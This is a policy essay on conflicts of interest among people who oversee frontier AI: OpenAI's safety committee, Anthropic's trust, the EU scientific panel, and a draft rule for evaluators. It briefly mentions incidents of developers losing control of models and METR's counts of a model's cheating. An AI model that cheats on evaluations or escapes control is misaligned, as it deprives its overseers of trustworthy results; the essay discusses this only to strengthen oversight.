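The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq mostly use fixed limits to decide whether a director is independent. On both exchanges, directors are not independent if they or a close relative received more than $120,000 from the company in any 12 months of the past three years. Fees for serving on the board don't count, so a director could earn $400,000 a year for board work and still be independent, but would not be after receiving $130,000 for consulting. Members of the audit committee may not accept any consulting fee from the company. This stricter rule would suit safety committees too, because it removes the benefits that management can most easily give or withdraw.

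The New York Stock Exchange doesn't treat even a large shareholding as a bar to independence, because it is concerned with independence from management. That makes sense for rules meant to protect shareholders from managers. But a safety-board member may have to protect the public from a decision that managers and shareholders both want. Such a member could own $10 million of the company's stock and still pass every exchange test.

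### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the new for-profit company. The safety committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

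The memorandum also requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. This requirement helps define improper influence because it limits the reasons directors may consider. For example, they may not consider the revenue OpenAI would lose by delaying a model.

The committee has used its powers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, quotes the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, who testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models and that its requests for more information had delayed others. Kolter said nobody had pushed back.

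#### Who chooses the overseers

The nonprofit's board appoints and can remove the company's directors, and it chooses its own members and committees. But nine of its 11 directors, including Altman, the chief executive, also sit on the company's board. The committee's independence from the company therefore depends on a board made up mostly of the company's directors.

The attorneys general secured some protection against this. Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter may not sit on the company's board, although he can attend its meetings and see its information. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a requirement that, within a year, at least two directors, including the committee's chair, serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI met this requirement in September by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who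 also joined the committee. Having a second separate director is an improvement, but the two can't outvote the other nine directors.

*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. Such a strong opinion might make Christiano harder on a model than another director would be, but it concerns the question he is there to judge, and he has published it. His statement does not mention pay or shares, and the California memorandum does not cover committee members' pay. The public therefore cannot learn from either document whether the people who can stop a release would lose money by doing so.

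The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, with no interest that "could compromise their judgment". The board itself decides who meets that standard, so directors judge their own colleagues. METR's conflict-of-interest question has the same weakness. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to publish which directors it considers independent and how it decided, which would at least let outsiders check.

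#### What the committee needs from the company

The committee can't oversee models without staff, documents and technical help, and most of these have to come from the company. OpenAI agreed to supply what the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about how much the nonprofit needs, its board decides. The company can't end the agreement without the nonprofit's consent. Evaluators would benefit from a similar contract, because it would entitle them to access that otherwise depends on the developer's goodwill.

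A right is less useful if nobody exercises it. *Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the committee's members are all part-time. They may have to rely on summaries written by the people whose work they are checking.

The nonprofit also received 26% of OpenAI's equity in the restructuring, a stake that Not For Private Gain currently values at close to $200 billion. If a delay cut OpenAI's value by 1%, the nonprofit would lose about $2 billion, twice the minimum it planned to give away this year. That loss could matter to a committee member who cared deeply about the nonprofit's medical grants, even if they owned no shares. The rule about considering only the mission doesn't entirely solve this, since a director could argue that the grants serve the mission too.

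### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic separated its overseers' finances from its own more cleanly. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of outsiders who elect a majority of the company's directors. Anthropic says the trustees own no equity in the company and don't share in its profits. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), citing the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, reports that the trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, receives a fixed annual fee. The Information has reported that trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

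A fixed fee doesn't rise or fall with the share price, but a trustee could still want to keep it, so it matters who can take it away. Under the design Anthropic published in 2023, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so a chief executive who disliked a trustee couldn't decline to renew the appointment. This gives trustees more protection than AI evaluators generally have.

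#### Who can overrule the trust

The trustees' protection is limited because a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without their consent, as the trust's designers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Fortune (2026) described a paper that rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's but identified investors' power to terminate the trust as the key difference between the two.

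The October prospectus moved much of the power from investors to insiders. The seven founders will hold a special share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and employees will get shares that let them vote on a limited set of questions. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Such an override could be useful because trustees who choose their own successors answer to almost nobody, and could become careless or develop strange ideas about the company's mission. But the founders run the company, and both they and the employees stand to gain from its growth. If a court or a public official held the override instead, it would still guard against bad trustees without giving that power to the people the trust is meant to check.

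The trust's own power is indirect. It can elect and remove most of the directors but can't dismiss the chief executive (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). Unlike OpenAI's committee, it doesn't appear to have the right to stop a particular release.

#### Trustees without shares, directors with them

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. *Who controls powerful AI?* (The Standard, 2026) lists the committee's members as Vas Narasimhan, who heads the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust's influence over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so its nominating committee doesn't have to be independent. Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee.

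From the 2027 annual meeting, outside directors will receive $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in shares, so more than three-quarters of their basic pay will be in shares. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Liddell also had a proposed $3 million share purchase in the offering, equal to about nine years of those share awards. Anthropic's lead independent director, Reed Hastings, holds only 9,410 share units, but a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of stock.

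Anthropic gives its trustees no shares, but it uses shares to pay the directors they elect, including the two who look most closely at safety.

### A public panel

No developer appoints or pays the members of the European Union's scientific panel, which advises the European Commission on enforcing the AI Act, especially against the makers of general-purpose models. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 experts on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They serve renewable 24-month terms and receive public money for tasks the Commission's AI Office requests. The Commission publishes their declarations of interest.

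| Body | Who appoints | Who pays | Who can remove or overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety committee | The nonprofit's board | Not covered in the California undertakings | The nonprofit's board |
| Anthropic's trust | Existing trustees, under the 2023 design | Anthropic, by fixed fee | Founders and employees together can overrule it |
| Anthropic's safety and risk committee | Anthropic's board, most of which the trust elects | Anthropic, in cash and shares | The trust can remove the directors it elects |
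| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | The European Commission | The Commission decides on reappointment |

Article 10 of the panel's rules, set out in the European Commission's *Independence, impartiality and objectivity* (2025), bars experts from being employed by an AI provider or having a contract with one "which could affect their independence". The qualifier is needed because anyone with a paid chatbot account has a contract with a provider. Experts must declare other interests that might compromise them, including relevant circumstances of close relatives, as the Commission's call for applications makes clear (European Commission, 2025).

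In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) had urged the Commission to go further and eliminate conflicts of interest instead of managing them. It argued that AI companies have spent years funding universities and think tanks as an indirect way to influence regulators. It also warned that a company could overturn a decision by showing that an expert was not impartial, as a drug company had done in an EU court that March. A conflict of interest can therefore help the company under scrutiny even if the expert treated it fairly or too harshly.

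The draft rules would have partly met this criticism. ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* quotes a draft clause that barred experts from having "financial or other interests" in a provider. Article 10 bans jobs and contracts but appears to require only that experts declare their shares. The draft was better on that point, because an expert can sell shares far more easily than a university can replace its funding, so a ban on shares would have excluded few good people from the panel.

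ICCL's wider demand, to exclude anyone whose university takes money from technology companies, is harder to meet. Most of the panel's experts work in academia, and the rule might remove many of them. ICCL anticipated this objection and argued that Europe's governments already fund the best academics, so the Commission would have plenty to choose from. ICCL may be right about academics in general, but far fewer people understand how to test a frontier model.

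The panel is independent, but it has much less power than OpenAI's committee because it can't stop a release from inside a company. Its experts can advise and raise alarms, and on 9 October they held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

### Should a safety overseer hold shares?

One argument for giving directors shares is that they would lose money if a model caused a disaster and the company then faced lawsuits and lost customers. Shares also give part-time directors a reason to read the documents and question management, particularly if they can't sell for years. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* reports that Anthropic justifies its executives' share awards partly as a way to align the executives' interests with long-term shareholder value.

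Overseers with no shares still have incentives that can bias them. They may become too cautious, because people will blame them if they approve a model that causes harm, but hardly anyone will notice if they delay a safe and useful one. Less careful rivals could then displace a developer that keeps losing business to needless delays. A director paid a flat fee may also defer to whoever decides on reappointment.

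The trouble is that shareholders bear only part of the harm from a disaster. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion. Delaying a model to fix a safety problem would reduce its value by 2%, or $20 billion. Releasing the model now carries some chance, p, of a disaster that would make the shares worthless and do another $10 trillion of harm to everyone else. If the delay would remove the risk, a director who thinks only about the shares will want it when

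p > 2%

Someone who counts all the harm will want it when

p > $20 billion ÷ $11 trillion ≈ 0.18%

The figures are invented, and they leave out what users would lose by waiting. The shares give the director the right incentive at a 3% risk, but at a 1% risk they give the director a reason to support a release that would do $110 billion of expected harm to avoid a $20 billion loss. Making the director hold the shares for ten years wouldn't change this, because harm to other people doesn't affect the share price unless courts make the company pay for it.

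The director's own loss from the delay may be modest. Four years of Anthropic's share awards would be worth $1.3 million at a constant price, and 2% of that is $26,000. Many directors would ignore that amount when lives were at stake, but it is still an unnecessary pressure. A $3 million share purchase would more than triple the loss.

On balance, members of a safety committee should be paid in cash and own no shares in the developer. The reasons for barring shareholders from leading audits apply even more strongly to them, because a safety committee can act on its conclusions. The other directors can represent shareholders' interests, and they usually hold plenty of stock already. The committee may be too cautious, but the board can address that risk by requiring it to explain each delay in writing. If a company insists on paying safety directors in equity, it should at least avoid options,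 whose holders gain when the share price rises but lose nothing more once it falls below the price at which they can buy.

A former employee who can't yet sell could advise the committee without a vote until the shares are gone.

### A grant to a member's university

In 2024 OpenAI's nonprofit gave the University of California, Berkeley, $950,000 for research on controlling very capable AI, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Suppose a Berkeley professor later joined OpenAI's safety committee.

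The exchange rules would almost certainly allow it. Nasdaq's limit on payments to an organisation applies if the director, or a close relative, is one of its executives, and a professor usually isn't. Even if the director were the university's president, the payments would break the limit only if they exceeded 5% of the university's annual revenue, which is $150 million at a university with $3 billion in revenue.

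The EU's ban on contracts might not apply either, because the agreement would be with the university, not the professor. The professor would have to declare the grant if a reasonable person might see it as a threat to impartiality. ICCL would presumably want someone else on the panel.

A judge following *Oracle* would want to know more, including where the money went. If it went to a department the professor has never worked with, it would be unlikely to affect a vote on a model's release. If it went to the professor's own laboratory, and the laboratory had an annual budget of $2 million, it would pay for almost half a year's work, and losing the next grant could mean dismissing students. A professor in that position shouldn't vote on the developer's safety decisions, even if the grant was for excellent safety research.

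A department head who spends part of each year asking technology companies for donations would fall between those two cases. Looking at any single grant would not uncover that tie. The committee should ask its academic members what they have received from the developer, and also whether they raise money from it and for whom. Members of OpenAI's committee also sit on the board of the nonprofit that makes the grants, so an academic member should stay out of any decision on grants to their own university.

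### A seat on a customer's board

Two directors who joined OpenAI's boards in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run financial companies that are OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain notes that both companies are significant enough for OpenAI to profile on its website. A director who runs a customer has a closer tie to OpenAI than one who sits on a customer's board, but neither tie necessarily makes a director fail the exchanges' independence tests.

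Suppose a bank with $20 billion in annual revenue pays $100 million a year to a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue, and the bank's chief executive sits on the developer's board. Nasdaq's limit is 5% of the recipient's revenue, here $2 billion. The New York Stock Exchange's limit is 2% of the revenue of the director's other company, here $400 million. The payments are well below both. If the director only sat on the bank's board, neither limit would apply, however much the bank paid.

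These limits cover only payments, but the developer might also offer the bank early access to a model, a discount, or computing capacity during a shortage. Suppose the bank plans to launch a service in March that relies on a new model, and the safety committee is considering delaying the model's release until May. The director has a direct interest in that vote and should withdraw. A decision about a biology model that the bank will never use doesn't raise the same concern.

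Withdrawing from votes won't resolve every conflict for a safety-committee member who is also a director of one of the developer's customers, because the member owes a duty to the customer as well. A bank's director on the committee might learn in confidence that a model sometimes leaks its users' data. The director would have good reason to warn the bank at once, but the developer would expect silence until it had fixed the fault. Withdrawing at that point wouldn't help, because the director would already know about the leak.

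Frequent withdrawals would also weaken a small committee. Anthropic's has two members, so if one steps aside, the other has to decide alone. An executive from a large customer may still be useful elsewhere on the board, where knowing what customers want helps. A developer would do better to choose a safety committee member whose other employer can wait until May.

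## A working definition, tried on hard cases

No existing rule covers evaluators, auditors and safety-board members together, but bribery law, auditing, arbitration and medicine already have most of the elements such a rule would need. The draft below is one way to combine them, and it uses "judge" to mean anyone in the three roles. People who think competent judges are very scarce, or that developers deserve less trust, would want to change some of its limits.

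1. Nobody may offer, give, promise or threaten to withdraw a benefit in order to affect a judge's conclusions by anything other than evidence and argument. It makes no difference whether the judge accepts or the conclusions change.
2. A judge may not hold or accept a benefit, whatever its purpose, if someone who relies on the conclusions and knows the relevant facts would trust them materially less because of it.
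3. Three benefits are always improper: a payment or other reward that depends on the conclusions, shares in the developer (except through a diversified fund), and job talks with the developer from the start of the work until three months after it ends.
4. A benefit is anything of value to the recipient, including access, computing, jobs, donations and the renewal of any of these.
5. It may come from the developer, its affiliates or staff, anyone acting at their direction, a competitor, or a donor with a large stake in either company.
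6. It may go to the judge or to the judge's employer, spouse, partner or dependants. A parent's, sibling's or adult child's job at the developer also counts if they work on or manage what the judge is assessing.
7. Judges disclose all such benefits from the past three years, with amounts, dates and their own role in the work.
8. The rules allow access, computing and workspace that the assessment needs, a normal fee fixed in advance, and hospitality worth up to $20 an occasion and $50 a year. None of this excuses an attempt to influence the judge.
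9. Once someone shows that a benefit exists and that no exception covers it, the judge has to show that it is harmless.
10. Someone outside both organisations applies these rules in writing before seeing the conclusions. That person may allow a forbidden tie if no equally good replacement exists and a reviewer without ties checks the work, and must publish the reasons.

### The choices behind the clauses

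**Who gives.** AEF-1's condition on control covers only the developer under evaluation, which limits paperwork but lets a competitor pay the evaluator. The draft includes competitors, as American heart specialists' rules do, and takes the phrase "at the direction of" from METR's donation policy. Donors are harder to cover. The SEC treats shares that an auditor holds through an intermediary as the auditor's own if the client makes up 20% or more of the intermediary's investments (diversified funds are exempt). A 20% threshold for donors would miss a foundation with $6 billion of assets that include $1 billion of a developer's shares (16.7%). A 10% threshold would cover that foundation, but pooled funds would have to ask more donors about their holdings.

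**Who receives the benefit.** The draft borrows its coverage of employers from section 208, the conflict-of-interest law for American officials, and its coverage of unmarried partners and some relatives' jobs from the SEC's rule. The SEC also adds holdings together. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), an audit firm can lose its independence if a group of its staff and their relatives report owning more than 5% of a client. That threshold would be useless for a developer worth $1 trillion, because a 5% stake would be worth $50 billion. Including employers matters more, since many benefits go to an evaluator's organisation, but a large university or consulting firm will have many ties its staff know nothing about.

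**What counts as a benefit.** The draft adopts the broad "anything of value" wording of federal bribery law and relies on exceptions to keep it workable. A list of forbidden gifts would be easier to follow, but developers could quickly find something that isn't on it. A benefit's influence also depends on who controls it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* describes a joint exercise in testing AI agents to which Kenya contributed fraud and phishing tasks, although the tests ran on the lead participant's platform. Similarly, a developer could give an evaluator computing resources that the developer can switch off at any time, or it could transfer them all at the start. The transfer would be worth the same amount but give the developer less power over the evaluator.

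The look-back period for ties varies. It is 12 months for related services under the EU's audit rules for online platforms, generally three years for arbitrators, and four years at *PNAS*. A long period reveals more but would exclude many people if every tie in it were disqualifying. The draft therefore requires disclosure of ties from the past three years and bans job talks for a much shorter time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that American audit firms have to describe their relationships with a client in writing before accepting the work and again every year. Embedded evaluators, who may stay for years, should do the same.

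Laws differ in how closely they require a benefit to be linked to the official's judgment. Federal bribery law requires an intended exchange, while section 208 applies to an official who merely owns the shares. Requiring intent gives people fair warning before they face prison, and section 208 avoids any inquiry into motives. The draft bans attempts at influence to cover the first kind of case and bans certain benefits to cover the second. CAQ (2021), from an American organisation for public company auditors, lists four things the SEC considers in an auditor's relationship with a client: whether it creates a shared or conflicting interest, has auditors check their own work, has them act as management, or makes them advocates for the client. Only the first is mainly about benefits, so an evaluator who tests a monitoring system she built needs a separate rule, even if she earned nothing from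 it.

The English legal test, a "real possibility of bias", would exclude more people than the SEC's test of whether an auditor is capable of impartial judgment. The draft definition uses METR's phrase "materially less trust" but applies it to someone who relies on the result. One practical way to judge what is material is to ask whether that person would want a second opinion after learning of the tie.

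The draft needs an exception for access because, without a waiver, it would exclude some people who can't be replaced. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* calls a blanket ban on prior connections both impractical and undesirable. Because waivers can become routine in a small field, the draft requires published reasons and a second reviewer.

**Who decides.** METR applies its own policy, and OpenAI's board decides which of its directors are independent. Both know the facts well but have a stake in the answer. Kalkar and colleagues would have evaluators chosen by a committee whose members serve fixed terms and step aside when they have conflicts. They also suggest that the body paying evaluators should not see the findings, because seeing them could threaten its impartiality. It would make sense to keep the findings from whoever rules on conflicts, too.

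No such committee exists yet, but a developer could fund one through a trust. Meta funded its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about users' posts, through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million. Separate trustees have to agree before a board member's contract ends. Kalkar and colleagues note that the arrangement has a weakness because the board still relies on Meta for more money.

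### Nine invented cases

In each case, an evaluator at a nonprofit with a $2 million budget is assessing a developer's model, and nobody has proposed a deal. The fixed limits cited are those that apply to American officials or auditors.

| Benefit | Exchange | Intent | Informed outsider | Fixed limits | The draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A $15 lunch with the developer's staff | Fine | Fine | Fine | Fine | Fine |
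| A flat fee from a pooled fund that developers don't control | Fine | Fine | Fine | Fine | Fine |
| $200,000 of free computing, used only for the evaluation | Fine | Fine | Fine | Fine | Fine |
| The same computing, used for unrelated research | Fine | Fine | Improper | Improper | Improper |
| A job offer midway, from a manager who hopes for a kinder report | Fine | Improper | Improper | Improper | Improper |
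| A spouse's $40,000 of shares in the developer | Fine | Fine | Improper | Improper | Improper |
| A $10,000 bonus after a kind report, never mentioned before | Unclear | Unclear | Improper | Improper | Improper |
| A $160,000 grant from a foundation with 15% of its assets in the developer's shares | Fine | Fine | Unclear | Fine | Disclose, and refuse if the nonprofit couldn't manage without it |
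| A $300,000 consulting contract from a competitor | Fine | Fine | Improper | Fine | Improper |

The tests give the same result for the lunch only because the hosts wanted nothing from it. If they had hoped to soften the report, the lunch would fail the intent test but still fall under the $20 limit. The evidence on doctors' meals gives reason to worry about small gifts even when the host means well. A strict evaluator can have its staff pay for their own lunch, which costs very little.

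Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could bring together the founding members of a fund for the pooled fee and provide its first money. That would be a reasonable start, but if the forum also chose the evaluators, an informed outsider would have good reason to doubt those evaluators.

Computing for unrelated research fails the outsider test because it equals 10% of the nonprofit's budget and the developer could take it away. At an organisation with a $50 million budget, the same computing would equal 0.4%, and an outsider might not care. A fixed limit on gifts would still ban it. The draft definition relies on the outsider's judgment instead, which makes it fairer to large evaluators but harder to apply.

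The job offer would be just as much of a problem for the report if it came from a recruiter who had never heard of the assessment. The offer would then pass the intent test, but the evaluator would still have a new salary to think about. The manager's motive should decide whether the developer faces a penalty, but it has no bearing on whether the evaluator can continue the assessment. She can probably continue if she declines the offer at once and reports it.

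Whether the bonus is improper under the exchange test depends on which version of the test is used. The developer paid it in return for a favorable report, but nobody had agreed on it when the evaluator wrote the report, so under *Snyder* it would be a reward rather than a bribe. It couldn't have influenced that report unless she had seen the developer reward others, but it could easily influence her next one. She should return the money. If she doesn't, someone else should do the developer's next assessment.

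Fixed limits help least with a foundation's grant. No rule for officials or auditors fits it well, and an outsider would need to know how the foundation treats grantees who publish bad news. The grant is 8% of the nonprofit's budget, and the nonprofit could probably replace that money. If it were 60%, the nonprofit should turn it down or stop assessing that developer.

Money from a competitor might make the evaluator too harsh, so rules written to stop leniency tend not to cover it. As with Goodfire, another evaluator should write the conclusions that affect the competitor.

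### What should follow from a finding

A tie that the exceptions allow, such as a flat fee, needs only disclosure. If an evaluator's spouse owns shares in the developer, the best remedy is to sell them, because the evaluator can then keep the assignment. If the developer is private and the shares can't be sold, the evaluator should recuse herself from the assessment.

Having one person withdraw works only when the tie is personal. If the competitor's contract is with the nonprofit, her colleagues depend on that contract too, so a different organisation has to take over. In either case, somebody without the tie should check any work she did after it began.

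If an evaluator with a hidden tie cleared a model, repeating the most important tests is usually a better remedy than discarding the report. Someone else should run them, and readers should know in the meantime that the clearance is in doubt. Kalkar and colleagues propose setting aside part of their pooled fund for such retesting, which neither the companies that pay into the fund nor the original evaluators could veto.

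An unfavourable report needs different treatment, because discarding it may be what the developer wants. A developer that expected a damaging report could offer its author a job and then complain that she had a conflict of interest. It should not be able to reject a report because of a tie it created itself. It is better to have someone check the findings and to leave them public in the meantime.

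Penalties should be for people who try to influence those who judge a developer, hide a tie or punish an honest report. A developer might owe a fine, and an evaluator might lose its official recognition. The AI Evaluator Forum also wants evaluators to be protected from retaliatory lawsuits. Such a lawsuit could frighten a small nonprofit more than losing a contract. Someone who forgot to list an old consulting fee should correct the form, and shouldn't be treated like someone who concealed it.

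### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure is the most popular remedy. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all conflict-of-interest policies include it. It is easy to do and lets readers decide how much to trust the result. But in some experiments, disclosure left the people who relied on advice worse off.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) report the best-known example in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, and Cain describes the method more fully in a dissertation of the same name. In the study, 147 students either estimated the value of coins in jars or advised those who did. The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers examined each jar closely, while estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away. Estimators and some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate. Other advisers earned more when it was too high, and only some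 of their estimators knew this.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of the error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosing the conflict raised the average advice by $4. Estimators moved only about $2.50 further from the advice, and that change was not statistically significant. Their average estimate was almost exactly right by luck, because people tended to undervalue the jars. But individual estimates were further off, and estimators earned $1.25 a round instead of $1.59.

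The researchers suggest two reasons. Advisers who expect people to discount their advice may exaggerate to make up for it, and they may feel less guilty about exaggerating once they have given a warning. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms further. Estimators also find it hard to ignore a number they have seen. In another study that Cain describes, 112 students answered factual questions after seeing a suggested answer. Warning them that it came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low, did not significantly change how much it influenced them.

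The coin experiment's weakness was that inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice. Cain therefore ran a similar experiment with 261 people, using the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which people could estimate better. Advisers also kept the same partner throughout, so they had a reputation to protect. Those paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000 on average. Those with a conflict of interest suggested about $236,000 when they kept it secret and $255,000 when they had to disclose it.

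Later research found that disclosure can instead make advice more accurate when advisers are able to refuse the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, first repeated the perverse result with a dot-counting task. Advisers with an unavoidable conflict overstated the number of dots by 92 on average if they had to disclose it, and by 29 if they didn't. When a new group of advisers could refuse the conflict, 63% accepted it without disclosure, but only 33% did when they would have to disclose it. Advice in this experiment overstated the number by 8 dots on average with disclosure and by 62 without. In a third experiment, 39% accepted the conflict without disclosure, 16% when disclosure was compulsory and 23% when it was voluntary.

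Disclosure rules should therefore work best on ties that an evaluator can refuse. She may turn down a gift, a consulting contract or job discussions if she knows that readers will see them. She can't refuse access to the model she is evaluating, so disclosing her dependence on it doesn't end it and might even make her feel freer to be lenient. A longer access agreement would protect her independence better than disclosure in that case.

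Some other experiments found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers had reputations, faced punishment or worked under strong ethical norms. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these studies made lying unrealistically easy to identify, because advisers often knew the range that contained the truth and gave an answer outside it. In real professional work, several answers are usually defensible. Cain and Banker have a stake in this argument, since Cain ran the original experiments, but their criticism fits AI evaluation well. METR, for example, had two ways of counting a model's cheating, and nobody could have called either one a lie.

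Deck and Tracy argue in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, based on another experiment with coin jars, that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But their advisers competed for the people who used the advice, while AI evaluators mostly compete for developers' business. More competition for that business could make evaluators more lenient.

None of these experiments involved AI evaluators, and most of the advisers were strangers playing for a few dollars. An evaluator who publishes her methods gives readers much more to check than a number on a slip of paper. The experiments are good evidence that disclosure isn't enough on its own, but they don't justify keeping ties secret.

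### Who has to prove what

A finding that someone has a conflict of interest describes their situation. Cain and Banker argue that a doctor biased by money usually asks sincerely what is best for the patient and leans towards the profitable answer without noticing, although people often picture a doctor who knowingly passes over the best treatment for a more profitable one. If most bias is unintentional in this way, an honest evaluator has no reason to take a finding as an insult, and her honesty doesn't refute it.

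Critics can point out a problem with disclosure without accusing anyone of being compromised. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the panel for naming its funders without giving amounts or conditions, and for not publishing its members' interests, but adds that this is "not evidence of capture". A ruling under the draft should likewise state a fact that anyone can check, such as "Her husband owns $40,000 of the developer's shares", rather than make an accusation such as "she is compromised".

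The finding isn't an accusation, so it doesn't need the proof an accusation would. The draft uses a rebuttable presumption, which holds until someone disproves it. Delaware courts usually presume that directors are independent, but the draft presumes the opposite when a benefit falls outside the exceptions. Once a critic shows that the benefit exists, the evaluator, auditor or board member who received it has to show that it is harmless.

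She could do that with a record showing that she had sold the shares or had only proofread the introduction. Her own assurance that she ignored the benefit wouldn't be enough, because people are bad at estimating their own bias. If a second team got a matching result, that would be a good reason to keep the report, but it wouldn't make the tie acceptable for her next assessment.

Evaluators should have to prove that their ties are harmless, mainly because they and the developer have the records. Suppose 100 evaluators have ties outside the exceptions and 30 of those ties are serious, but critics can prove only 10 because the contracts are confidential. If critics had the burden of proof, 20 evaluators with serious ties would stay. If the evaluators had it, all 30 would be removed, along with perhaps 10 of the 70 with harmless ties who had lost the paperwork.

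Shifting the burden therefore removes 30 more people, 20 of whom have serious ties. In the earlier cyberattack example, keeping a conflicted evaluator caused $1 million of expected harm, and an equally good replacement cost $100,000. With those figures, the shift would cost $3 million and prevent $20 million of expected harm. If the only replacements were novices, each exclusion would cost $1.7 million, or $51 million in all. The presumption would then do more harm than good unless the outside decision-maker granted waivers freely.

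The presumption should never apply to penalties. Anyone who wants to fine a developer for trying to buy a report, or to end an evaluator's career for selling one, should have to prove the attempt or the sale.
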